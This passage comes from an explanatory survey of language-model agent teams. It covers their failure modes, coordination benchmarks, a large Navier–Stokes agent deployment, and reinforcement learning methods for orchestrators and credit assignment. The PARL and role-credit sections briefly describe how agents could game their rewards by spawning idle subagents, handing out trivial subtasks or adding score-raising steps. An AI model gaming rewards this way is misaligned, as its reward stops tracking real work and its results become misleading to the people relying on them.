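Less capable models wrote programs that cooperated less well, and even strong models had lapses. In one of the Test-Time kitchens, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 when paired with copies of themselves and 120 when paired with each other. None of these games included a human partner, and a bot trained on old games doesn't tire of a partner or change its mind about what to cook, as a person might. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

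Writing a program in advance is also easier in one way than working with a partner through conversation, because the model can test and correct its strategy before anyone depends on it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two language models half of the information needed for a simple task and let them talk. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did worse in pairs than a single copy with all the information. The weakest models' success rates fell by about half, and the strongest models' fell much less. The partners shared a language but often failed to ask each other for the missing facts.

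## Language-model teams that were not trained together, 2023 to 2026

The agents of 2016 had to invent a code before they could communicate, and agents from separate training runs seldom shared one. Language models learn human languages before joining a team, so two models from rival companies can discuss a plan in English without having trained together. They still have to decide what to say, to whom, and when a message is worth sending.

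Developers measure communication between agents in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If ten agents each send one 500-token message to all the others, together they write 5,000 tokens and read 45,000. Everything an agent reads also takes up part of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

From 2023, developers mostly settled these questions by hand. They wrote each agent a prompt stating its job and whom it should report to, and relied on what the models could already do.

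### Who talks to whom

In one common arrangement, a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides the task among subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial example that answers questions by searching the web. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates several subagents and gives each an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either creates more subagents or passes everything to another agent, which adds citations. Subagents can't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent can't redirect them while they work.

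The first instruction therefore matters a great deal. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) review the mixed evidence on debate in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Some studies reported gains, but others found that debate often did no better than one model reasoning step by step, despite using far more computation. Agents sometimes gave in to a wrong majority.

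Other teams have fixed roles, often modeled on jobs in a company. In ChatDev, which writes software, agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester pass the work along in a set order. Agents that use a shared board need neither a manager nor a set order, because each agent posts its results where all the others can read them and chooses its own next step.

### What goes wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started from the observation that such teams often scored barely higher than a single agent. They collected 1,642 records of teams at work in seven popular systems, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

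| Group | Share of failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Design of the system** | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop |
| **Misalignment between agents** | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task |
| **Checking the result** | 23.5% | Checking wrongly, checking too little |

Many of these failures have little to do with language. A single agent can also repeat a step or stop too late, so the figures show how teams fail but not how many of the failures teamwork caused. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and the exact shares have probably changed since. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a newer classification focused on communication. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behaviour does no harm.

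Some failures came purely from formatting errors. AgentVerse, a hand-built team, begins by asking a model to recruit a set number of agents in an exact format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that when AgentVerse used a small Qwen model, formatting errors caused 57 per cent of its failures on a mathematics test and 53 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The arrangement also affects the kind of mistake a team makes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasts that went wrong. In a team whose members criticised one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a pipeline, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. A team that had to reach consensus settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, but they match the review by Park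 and colleagues.

### Two halves of a maze

Cemri and colleagues studied whole systems, in which many things can fail at once, while Sun and colleagues studied only the conversation between agents. In one of their tasks, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find a route through a 7 × 7 maze. One saw the left-hand columns and the start, and the other saw the right-hand columns and the goal.

The first agent asked where the goal was and what the right half looked like. The second replied with a combined map of both halves and a five-square route. In the same message, it listed the squares on the route as open and declared the task finished, but its map showed a wall on the second square. The first agent could have found the contradiction by tracing the route on the map, but the conversation ended before it could reply.

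These agents asked for the missing facts and combined their views, and they failed only because no agent recomputed the answer. Sun and colleagues checked every conversation for four habits: basing each claim on something one of the agents had seen, asking for missing facts, combining both views before proposing an answer, and recomputing a partner's answer before accepting it. At least two of the four were missing in 67 per cent of failed conversations.

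The full experiment gave each of the eleven models 50 attempts at each of 32 tasks in each condition. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, a single agent received the same two partial views that a pair would have had:

| Type of task | One agent, full information | One agent, two partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spatial, such as mazes** | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
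| **Relational, such as family trees** | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| **Constraints, such as timetables** | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On average, pairs of agents scored 28 per cent lower than a single agent that had both agents' views. Sun and colleagues call this loss the collaboration tax. The single agent merged the two views with little loss, so the models could do the reasoning. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the pairs' loss came from having to reason through a conversation.

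Prompts that required all four habits closed about 38 per cent of the gap (±14 points), and the conversations became shorter. The most important instruction was to recompute in spatial tasks, to name the source of each claim in relational tasks, and to ask questions in constraint tasks.

The experiment measures how much worse agents do when information is divided between them, although there is no practical reason to divide a maze that one agent can see whole. In practice, information may be too large for one context window or may reach different agents separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a related test with groups of four. The facts that all members knew favoured the wrong choice, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly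 about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other Claude models 17 to 36 per cent.

### More agents, more attempts

To find out whether a team is worth having, one has to separate teamwork from extra work. Suppose an agent solves a problem 20 per cent of the time. If N agents try separately, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent agents succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. A team of five that succeeds 60 per cent of the time therefore has three times the success rate of one agent, but does worse than five agents working without communication.

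This is why best-of-N, in which N agents work separately and a test or a judge picks the best answer, is the proper baseline. The real figure is often lower than the formula gives, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on a programming project, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. If there is no way to recognise a good answer, researchers can let the separate agents vote instead.

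A fair comparison also needs a matched token budget, since team members use tokens on messages as well as on the task. Anthropic's research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on an internal evaluation. But single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the team used about fifteen times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the team's token use at 3.75 times that of a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-search benchmark, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

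Anthropic concluded that such teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. This is useful when the work doesn't fit in one context window. The 90 per cent figure does not show that the team would beat several separate agents given the same number of tokens.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models manage a team. It has 400 problems of eight types, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a computer fault and writing a survey from many papers. The managing model, called the orchestrator, may not use tools or answer by itself, and it does not see all of the task's material. It has to create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed pool, and combine their results.

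GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. A language model graded the process and rated orchestrators higher at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash gained more from running them in parallel, because the time saved depends on how little the agents wait for or repeat one another's work.

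Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears both as an orchestrator and as a single agent. It averaged 33.1 with subagents and 23.8 alone, though it did better alone at downloading files and finding faults. Gao and colleagues did not give the two setups equal budgets, and the orchestrator could use other companies' models, so the nine-point difference doesn't show that teamwork helped.

### Teams against separate attempts

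Park and colleagues ran the fairer test, with identical agents that had no roles and shared a board. Each agent claimed a numbered slot, announced an approach that no other agent had taken, and posted findings with evidence that others could reproduce. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep one variation of its own even then.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules players have to discover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as follows:

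| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Games solved by the best of the separate agents** | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| **Games solved by the team** | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| **Separate agents needed to match the team** | 13 | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so the first two rows are not a matched comparison. But the 13 and 33 separate agents used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched, so reaching that level took fewer tokens with communication. The gain came from a handful of games. In one, all 64 separate attempts failed, while teams of five won 65 per cent of the time. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on this benchmark, so the low scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

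Teams did worse when resources were short. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better than teams. When five team members had to share the number of moves one agent normally gets, they did worse than a single agent in both games tested.

A simple model explains why sharing helps on long tasks. Let X_ij be the time agent i needs for step j. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every step alone, whereas a team moves on as soon as anyone has completed the current step:

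T_separate = min_i Σ_j X_ij

T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, and agent B needs four and two. Working alone, each agent takes six hours. If A does the first step and passes the result to B, who does the second, the team finishes in three hours. With only one step, the formulas give the same time for working separately and as a team.

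The model depends on agents being able to tell when they have finished a step. In ARC-AGI-3 they can, because the game moves to the next level, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official check runs only at the end. A single agent succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time there, and a team of two succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time. Taking the better result from two agents working separately gave 62.4 per cent. Two team runs are too few to show that talking did harm, but the results show no benefit over a second attempt.

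In one task, agents had to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the description on the board, without reading the first agent's code, and made a more thorough search fast enough to use. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883 with the same total working hours. The previous record was 0.894.

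Agents can also exchange test results instead of descriptions. In *TEX*, Gokul, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had several agents write repairs for software faults, along with tests. The system runs every test against every repair and gives each agent the results that concern its own work. The method reached 86.4 per cent on a standard benchmark, 9.0 points more than a single agent. Choosing one of the final attempts at random still gave 84.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from better attempts rather than from picking the best one.

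A search for security flaws gave a less favourable result. Anthropic let 45 agents coordinate on a forum and compared them with separate agents assigned to particular parts of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, and the separate agents were restricted to that code. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team's advantage came largely from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find.

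### Ten thousand agents

The largest known deployment of a language-model team solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

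OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September 2026, using an internal model that was still in training. It divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them this result.

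Later it used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received one of these prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and verify it.

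The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent far more effort on their own work than on starting conversations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

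OpenAI discloses little about how the agents worked together. It describes who could message whom only at the level of groups, and doesn't say what the messages looked like, whether any agent directed the others, or whether it trained the model to cooperate. It also reports no comparison with agents working separately on the same budget. The result shows that an enormous team can solve a problem of this difficulty with people redirecting it along the way, but how much the messages contributed is unknown.

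### For and against designing by hand

Hand-designed teams already work in commercial products, and people can inspect them. When two subagents search for the same thing, a developer can find the instruction that caused the duplication and rewrite it. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the developers added rules to the prompt: one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The prompts that Sun and colleagues wrote also took little effort and required no change to the models.

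But every such rule depends on a guess about the task. A number that suits web research may be wrong for other tasks, and Anthropic itself warned in 2025 that most programming offered less work to do in parallel. Gao and colleagues accept that fixed designs are easier to control and analyse, but argue that they carry over poorly to new tasks. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that hand-written roles would fall out of use, much as prompts like "let's think step by step" did once training had taught models to reason. Models would then learn by trial and error how many subagents to create and how to divide the work.

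Anthropic's later experiments partly support this prediction. Groups of up to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents made hundreds of conflicting changes, few of which entered the final program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

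Those differences could come from general ability as much as from any practice in teamwork. Training a model specifically to manage others does not guarantee success. Kimi K2.5, which its developers trained as an orchestrator, averaged 32.8 on SwarmBench, well behind GPT-5.4 and slightly behind Claude Haiku 4.5.

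## Reinforcement learning for language-model teams, 2025 and 2026

Prompts can specify how a language model should behave in a team, but they don't change its weights. In 2025 researchers began to train models for teamwork, using the reinforcement learning methods already used to train single models to reason and use tools.

### How one model learns from reward

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. It reads the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, and picks one. An attempt, or rollout, is everything the model writes while working on one task, including its calls to tools such as a search engine. When the attempt ends, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code, and returns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the tokens in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely.

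To tell good attempts from bad ones, training needs a baseline. PPO gets it from a critic, which for a language model means training a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from 2024, needs no critic. The model makes K attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt with the whole group:

A_j = (r_j − mean(r_1, …, r_K)) / std(r_1, …, r_K)

Here r_j is the reward of attempt j, A_j is its advantage, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the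 task.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. A successful attempt may include a mistake that the model later corrected, and training makes that mistake more likely too. This matters less over many attempts, because mistakes occur more often in failures than in successes.

### What changes when the attempt belongs to a team

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, describes a team's attempt as a graph of events, including the orchestrator's decisions, messages, tool calls and the merging of results. A single agent's attempt is the simplest case, in which the events form a line.

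In a Dec-POMDP, the set of agents is fixed. Zhang lets this set change at every step, because creating a subagent is itself an action. The same orchestrator may use three subagents on one attempt and forty on the next, which is a problem for a central critic like MAPPO's that takes an input of fixed size.

The reward also has to cover far more text. Suppose fifty subagents write two million tokens and the team gets the answer right. GRPO gives all two million tokens the same positive advantage, including those of a subagent that spent an hour researching the wrong company. A message that points out a fatal flaw in the plan may have saved the attempt, but it gets no more credit than routine messages. Zhang argues, without proving it or quantifying the rate, that the effect of any single decision becomes harder to separate from noise as attempts get longer.

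### The first methods

The first methods trained every agent on the team's shared reward, without dividing it among them. In MAPoRL (February 2025), several models answer a question separately, discuss it and revise their answers. ReMA (March 2025) splits the reasoning between one agent that plans and monitors the work and another that carries it out.

MAGRPO, from August 2025, applies GRPO's comparison of repeated attempts to whole teams. A team attempts the same task several times, and each agent learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the others. If four attempts earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Every agent in the best attempt receives the same advantage, (6 − 4) / 1.41 = 1.41, even if one contributed only a code comment.

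In all three methods, the designer chooses the number of agents and their roles. This suits a discussion between two or three models but is less useful for a research task, where the number of subagents should depend on the question.

### Kimi K2.5 and its trained orchestrator

The best-documented attempt to train that decision comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The orchestrator is a language model with one tool for creating a subagent with a name and a written role, and another for assigning it a task. The subagents work at the same time, and each returns one message when it finishes. Nobody specifies the roles or the number of subagents in advance.

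PARL trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations, much like web search results. Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them. The first is credit assignment, since the final answer alone doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. The second is stability, since the subagents don't change while the orchestrator is learning. This removes the non-stationarity that troubled independent learners in the 1990s. The drawback is that the subagents don't improve at their own tasks.

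The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r_PARL = λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the task. Training on it alone tends to produce what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. This resembles the safe corner of the climbing game. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first receives less reward than one that doesn't delegate, so it stops delegating before it has learned to do it well. The term r_parallel therefore rewards it for creating subagents.

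The orchestrator can exploit that reward by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could still collect both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, so Moonshot lowers λ_1 and λ_2 to zero over the course of training, until only the result is rewarded. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule and that there is no theory for choosing it.

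A further safeguard is the way Moonshot counts steps. It divides an attempt into stages and charges each stage only for its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Suppose a search needs 60 steps. These are some ways to organise it:

| Arrangement | Total subagent steps | Critical steps |
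|---|---|---|
| **Three subagents with 20 steps each** | 60 | 21 |
| **Three subagents with 5, 5 and 50 steps** | 60 | 51 |
| **The even split, plus ten subagents that waste 20 steps each** | 260 | 21 |

Because training limits critical steps, the orchestrator benefits from dividing the work evenly. The ten useless subagents neither help nor hurt it, because critical steps measure waiting time and not total computation. Training therefore gives the orchestrator little incentive to save computation.

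Moonshot also chose tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large sets of files. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. The learning rule is close to GRPO but doesn't divide by the spread, so in the example with two successes out of eight, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. It also excludes any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training.

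### How much the swarm gained

These are the scores of K2.5 working alone and with subagents. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch asks for large collections of them. Moonshot built the third test itself, out of tasks that suit parallel work:

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| **BrowseComp** | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| **WideSearch** | 72.7 | 79.0 |
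| **Moonshot's internal test** | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp probably comes from extra context space. A single agent fills up its context window on a long search, whereas each subagent starts with an empty one and returns only its findings. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history each time the window filled up, it scored 74.9, which is only 3.5 points below the swarm.

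The gain in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the advantage grew as the required score rose. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that running time fell by 80 per cent in internal tests and that the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

Neither result comes from an equal-budget comparison. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own. The scores also compare a swarm with one agent, but measuring PARL's contribution would require comparing a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. K2.5 had learned to manage copies of its earlier versions, so unfamiliar subagents may partly explain its weak results on SwarmBench.

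Moonshot AI followed with K2.6 in April 2026. *Kimi K2.6* gives the new limits as 300 subagents and 4,000 steps but doesn't explain how the company trained the larger swarm. On BrowseComp, K2.6 scored 83.2 alone and 86.3 with subagents, again a gain of about three points. K2.6 alone also beat the K2.5 swarm on both BrowseComp and WideSearch, where it scored 80.8. On these tests, a few months of general improvement in the model raised scores more than a hundred subagents did. Moonshot has since presented a much larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026).

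### Credit for agents, roles and turns

PARL avoids having to determine which subagent earned the reward. A method that also trains the subagents can either give each one the full team reward or try to estimate each one's contribution and reward it accordingly.

Even without dividing the reward, the baseline needs care. Suppose an orchestrator calls a search agent on every task and a repair agent only when things are going badly. The search agent's attempts earn 8 and 10, and the repair agent's earn 0 and 2. If GRPO puts all four in one group, the mean is 5 and the spread 4.12:

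| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, one common group | Advantage, one group per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search agent, worse attempt** | 8 | +0.73 | −1 |
| **Search agent, better attempt** | 10 | +1.21 | +1 |
| **Repair agent, worse attempt** | 0 | −1.21 | −1 |
| **Repair agent, better attempt** | 2 | −0.73 | +1 |

When the agents share a group, training reinforces everything the search agent did and discourages everything the repair agent did, including its good work. Dr. MAS avoids this by computing the mean and spread of rewards separately for each agent. According to Zhang, its developers found that plain GRPO made team training unstable and that adjusting the usual settings didn't fix it.

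SHARP goes further and estimates each agent's contribution with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is how much it improves the result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose agent A alone would score 0.2, agent B alone 0.4, and the two together 1. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.4. B's credit is 0.6, and the two credits add up to the whole reward. But ten agents can form 1,024 different teams, counting the empty one, so SHARP has to estimate the value from a sample. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of agents, which a swarm like Kimi's doesn't have.

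Other methods assign credit by role. MALT trains a separate scoring model for each role, while MATPO uses a single model as both planner and worker and calculates a separate advantage for each. MARSHAL assigns credit to individual turns, the periods in which one agent acts before another takes over. Scores for roles and turns arrive during the attempt, which gives agents more feedback to learn from but also more ways to exploit the scoring, for example by adding steps that raise their scores without helping with the task.

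*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each agent in plain language instead of numbers. Each agent's policy is a set of written instructions for a language model. After a batch of attempts, a central critic, also a language model, reads the full record and describes how each agent's actions helped or hurt the result. Further model calls turn these comments into suggested changes, merge the suggestions from several attempts, and rewrite each agent's instructions. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, as in COMA. The model's weights never change, so the method also works with models that outsiders can't retrain.

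They compared it with two methods that use fixed prompts, with Symbolic, which also has a central critic and written corrections but doesn't separate the agents' contributions, and with four other methods that improve their own prompts or reflect on their mistakes. These are some of the results after five rounds of training, where the fixed prompt is the one that asks the model to reason step by step:

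| Task | Fixed prompt | Symbolic | Best other method | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotPotQA, questions with several steps** | 38.8 | 44.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| **MATH, mathematics problems** | 23.2 | 38.8 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| **Overcooked, forced coordination** | 73.3 | 104.2 | 138.5 | 148.9 |
| **Overcooked, coordination ring** | 140.0 | 148.5 | 163.8 | 184.4 |
| **Pistonball, 20 agents moving a ball** | −11.5 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 22.9 |

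Individual credit can't explain all of LangMARL's large lead over Symbolic, because methods designed for single agents, which assign no credit within a team, also beat Symbolic on these five tasks. LangMARL beat the best of these methods by only one or two points on question answering and mathematics. Its lead was larger in the games, where one would expect credit assignment to help most because agents have fixed roles or see only a small part of the scene.

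### The worth of a single message

For learned communication, the most useful thing to know is how much a particular message contributed. C3 estimates this by replacing the message. It keeps the conversation up to that point, samples other messages that the agent could have sent, and compares the results:

credit(m) = R(m) − average of R(m′)

R(m) is the reward after the actual message, and each m′ is a substitute. If the team succeeds after the actual message and after one of four substitutes, the credit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it succeeds after all five, the message gets no credit. This is COMA's counterfactual advantage applied to language. COMA's critic could rate every alternative because a StarCraft unit has only a few actions. C3 has to sample substitutes because the number of messages an agent could write is unlimited.

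It also passes the test that Lowe and colleagues set in 2019, because a message gets credit only if it changes what happens next. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, since an attempt with 200 messages and four substitutes for each needs 800 alternative results.

Zhang's survey covers 84 hand-picked works. It classes 23 of them as assigning rewards or credit down to the level of agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to turns and 2 to messages. One of the two message-level works rewards messages according to a debate's outcome. Only the other, C3, estimates what would have happened without the message.

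Assigning credit for the orchestrator's decisions is similarly difficult. Once it creates a subagent, there is no record of how the same attempt would have gone without that subagent. PARL's bonus for creating subagents stands in for the missing comparison. And if the orchestrator rightly does the work itself, there is no subagent to credit.

Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The teams in the survey stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. An orchestrator trained to make this decision would weigh the expected gain from another step against the resources it would use. One person assembled and labelled this collection, which isn't a complete list of the field, so the counts are a rough guide to where the work was concentrated in May 2026.

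*Kimi K2.5* describes a related method for single models. In alternate phases of training, if the model already solves a task reliably, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a length limit. Moonshot sets the limit from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. The method cut an earlier Kimi model's output by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. It teaches a model to finish sooner, which is easier than learning whether one more subagent would be worth adding.

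*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (July 2026) extends the work on counterfactual credit. It introduces CREDIT, which covers how agents acquire evidence, pass it on and use it. CREDIT replays cases to estimate what the information contributed. Like LangMARL, it improves the agents' prompts, not their weights.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), from October, deals with a weakness of all such comparisons. If a team does better after one message than after another, it may simply have been lucky. The paper's method, TWICE, changes one of an agent's decisions and keeps the random events the same in both versions. The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

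Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

If each result has a variance of 0.25 and the two are independent, their difference has a variance of 0.5. If shared randomness gives them a correlation of 0.9, that variance falls to 0.05, and a tenth as many replays give the same precision. The method needs tools that always return the same result, or stored copies of their results, so it can use web search only with saved pages. In principle, the same method could let C3 make its comparisons with fewer replays.

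### Why few outsiders can repeat this

Before a model can learn from a team's attempt, the whole team has to make it. Zhang estimates the cost of one attempt as

C ≈ Σ_i ( L_i · c_tok + T_i · c_tool ) + C_orch

where L_i is the number of tokens subagent i processes, T_i is its number of tool calls, c_tok and c_tool are the costs of each, and C_orch is the cost of the orchestrator. GRPO multiplies this by the size of the group. Suppose 100 subagents use 20,000 tokens each. One attempt takes 2 million tokens, eight attempts at the same task take 16 million, and an update based on 64 tasks takes about a billion. After 127 such updates, the training run would have used as many tokens as OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem. A lab with that much computing power also has to wait for the slowest subagent in every attempt while the others sit idle.

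Researchers have found ways to reduce this waste. MarsRL runs different stages of different attempts at the same time, so fewer agents wait. Agent Lightning separates running the agents from training them, so training can use attempts as they finish. Context-Folding compresses each completed branch of work into a short summary. Moonshot began PARL with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

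Most academic teams still train on attempts of 10 to 100 steps, far below the 1,500 that Moonshot reports for K2.5. Zhang suspects that these teams' results make credit assignment look easier than it is at full scale, because it is easier to tell which decision mattered in a short attempt. The methods that could help most with long attempts, such as C3 and SHARP, also need the most extra computing. Moonshot has released the K2.5 model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a swarm, but it hasn't published enough about its data and training settings for others to train one the same way.

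## Learning when to share information: the s3 experiments, 2026

PARL trains one agent to divide the work, and its subagents communicate only by reporting back when they finish. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, November 2026) trained teams in which no agent is assigned to divide the work. Each team consists of N copies of one language model, with no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send a message and when to read one.

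### The set-up and the reward

Agents have one tool that sends text to a teammate or to the whole team, and another that returns their unread messages. When a message arrives, the recipient gets a notice that names the sender but doesn't include the text, and then decides whether to read it. Agents never see each other's reasoning. The system generates their text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens, so that notices can arrive between pieces and one agent's long reasoning doesn't hold up the others. An agent with nothing to do can stop, and it uses no tokens until a new message restarts it.

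The agents get random names, from agent_1 to agent_64, in every attempt, so they cannot settle on a rule such as "agent_1 collects the answers". Other-play shuffled the colours in Hanabi for a similar reason. The prompt gives the agents some help by explaining the tools and the goal and suggesting what kinds of information to send.

The whole team receives one reward:

R = S · (1 − 0.25 · min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed))

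S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds on half its token allowance earns 0.875, and a team that fails earns 0 however little it wrote. If failing teams also lost points for using tokens, a team that was doing badly could gain by giving up early. Jha and colleagues decided against adding up the agents' individual successes, because a larger team would then earn more just for being larger. Messages have no reward or penalty of their own, but they do use up tokens.

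Training compares eight teams that attempt the same problem separately, using GRPO's formula with a whole team in place of a single attempt. If two teams succeed using half their token allowance and six fail, the successful teams have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. The token penalty matters only when successful teams differ in how much they write. If one had used 20 per cent of its allowance and the other 80 per cent, their advantages would be +1.92 and +1.53.

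The communication penalty matters much more once every team succeeds. Suppose four teams score 0.95 and four score 0.90. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is only 0.025, turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so training pushes hard towards brevity.

Every token that a team's members write, including their messages, gets the team's advantage. The method does not estimate how much a particular message contributed, as C3 does, or send a correction from the receiver back to the sender, as DIAL does. A way of communicating becomes more common only because teams that use it do better than other teams on the same problem.

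### Pooling and searching

Jha and colleagues chose two tasks on which team size has opposite effects. In the first, each agent receives a number from 1 to 99, written out in English, and the team has to return all the numbers in ascending order. The team succeeds if any agent returns a complete, correct list. Sorting is easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in pooling the numbers.

Suppose each transfer of a number from one agent to another succeeds with probability q, counting the sending, the reading and the noting down. The chance that a particular agent ends up with everything is

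q^(N − 1)

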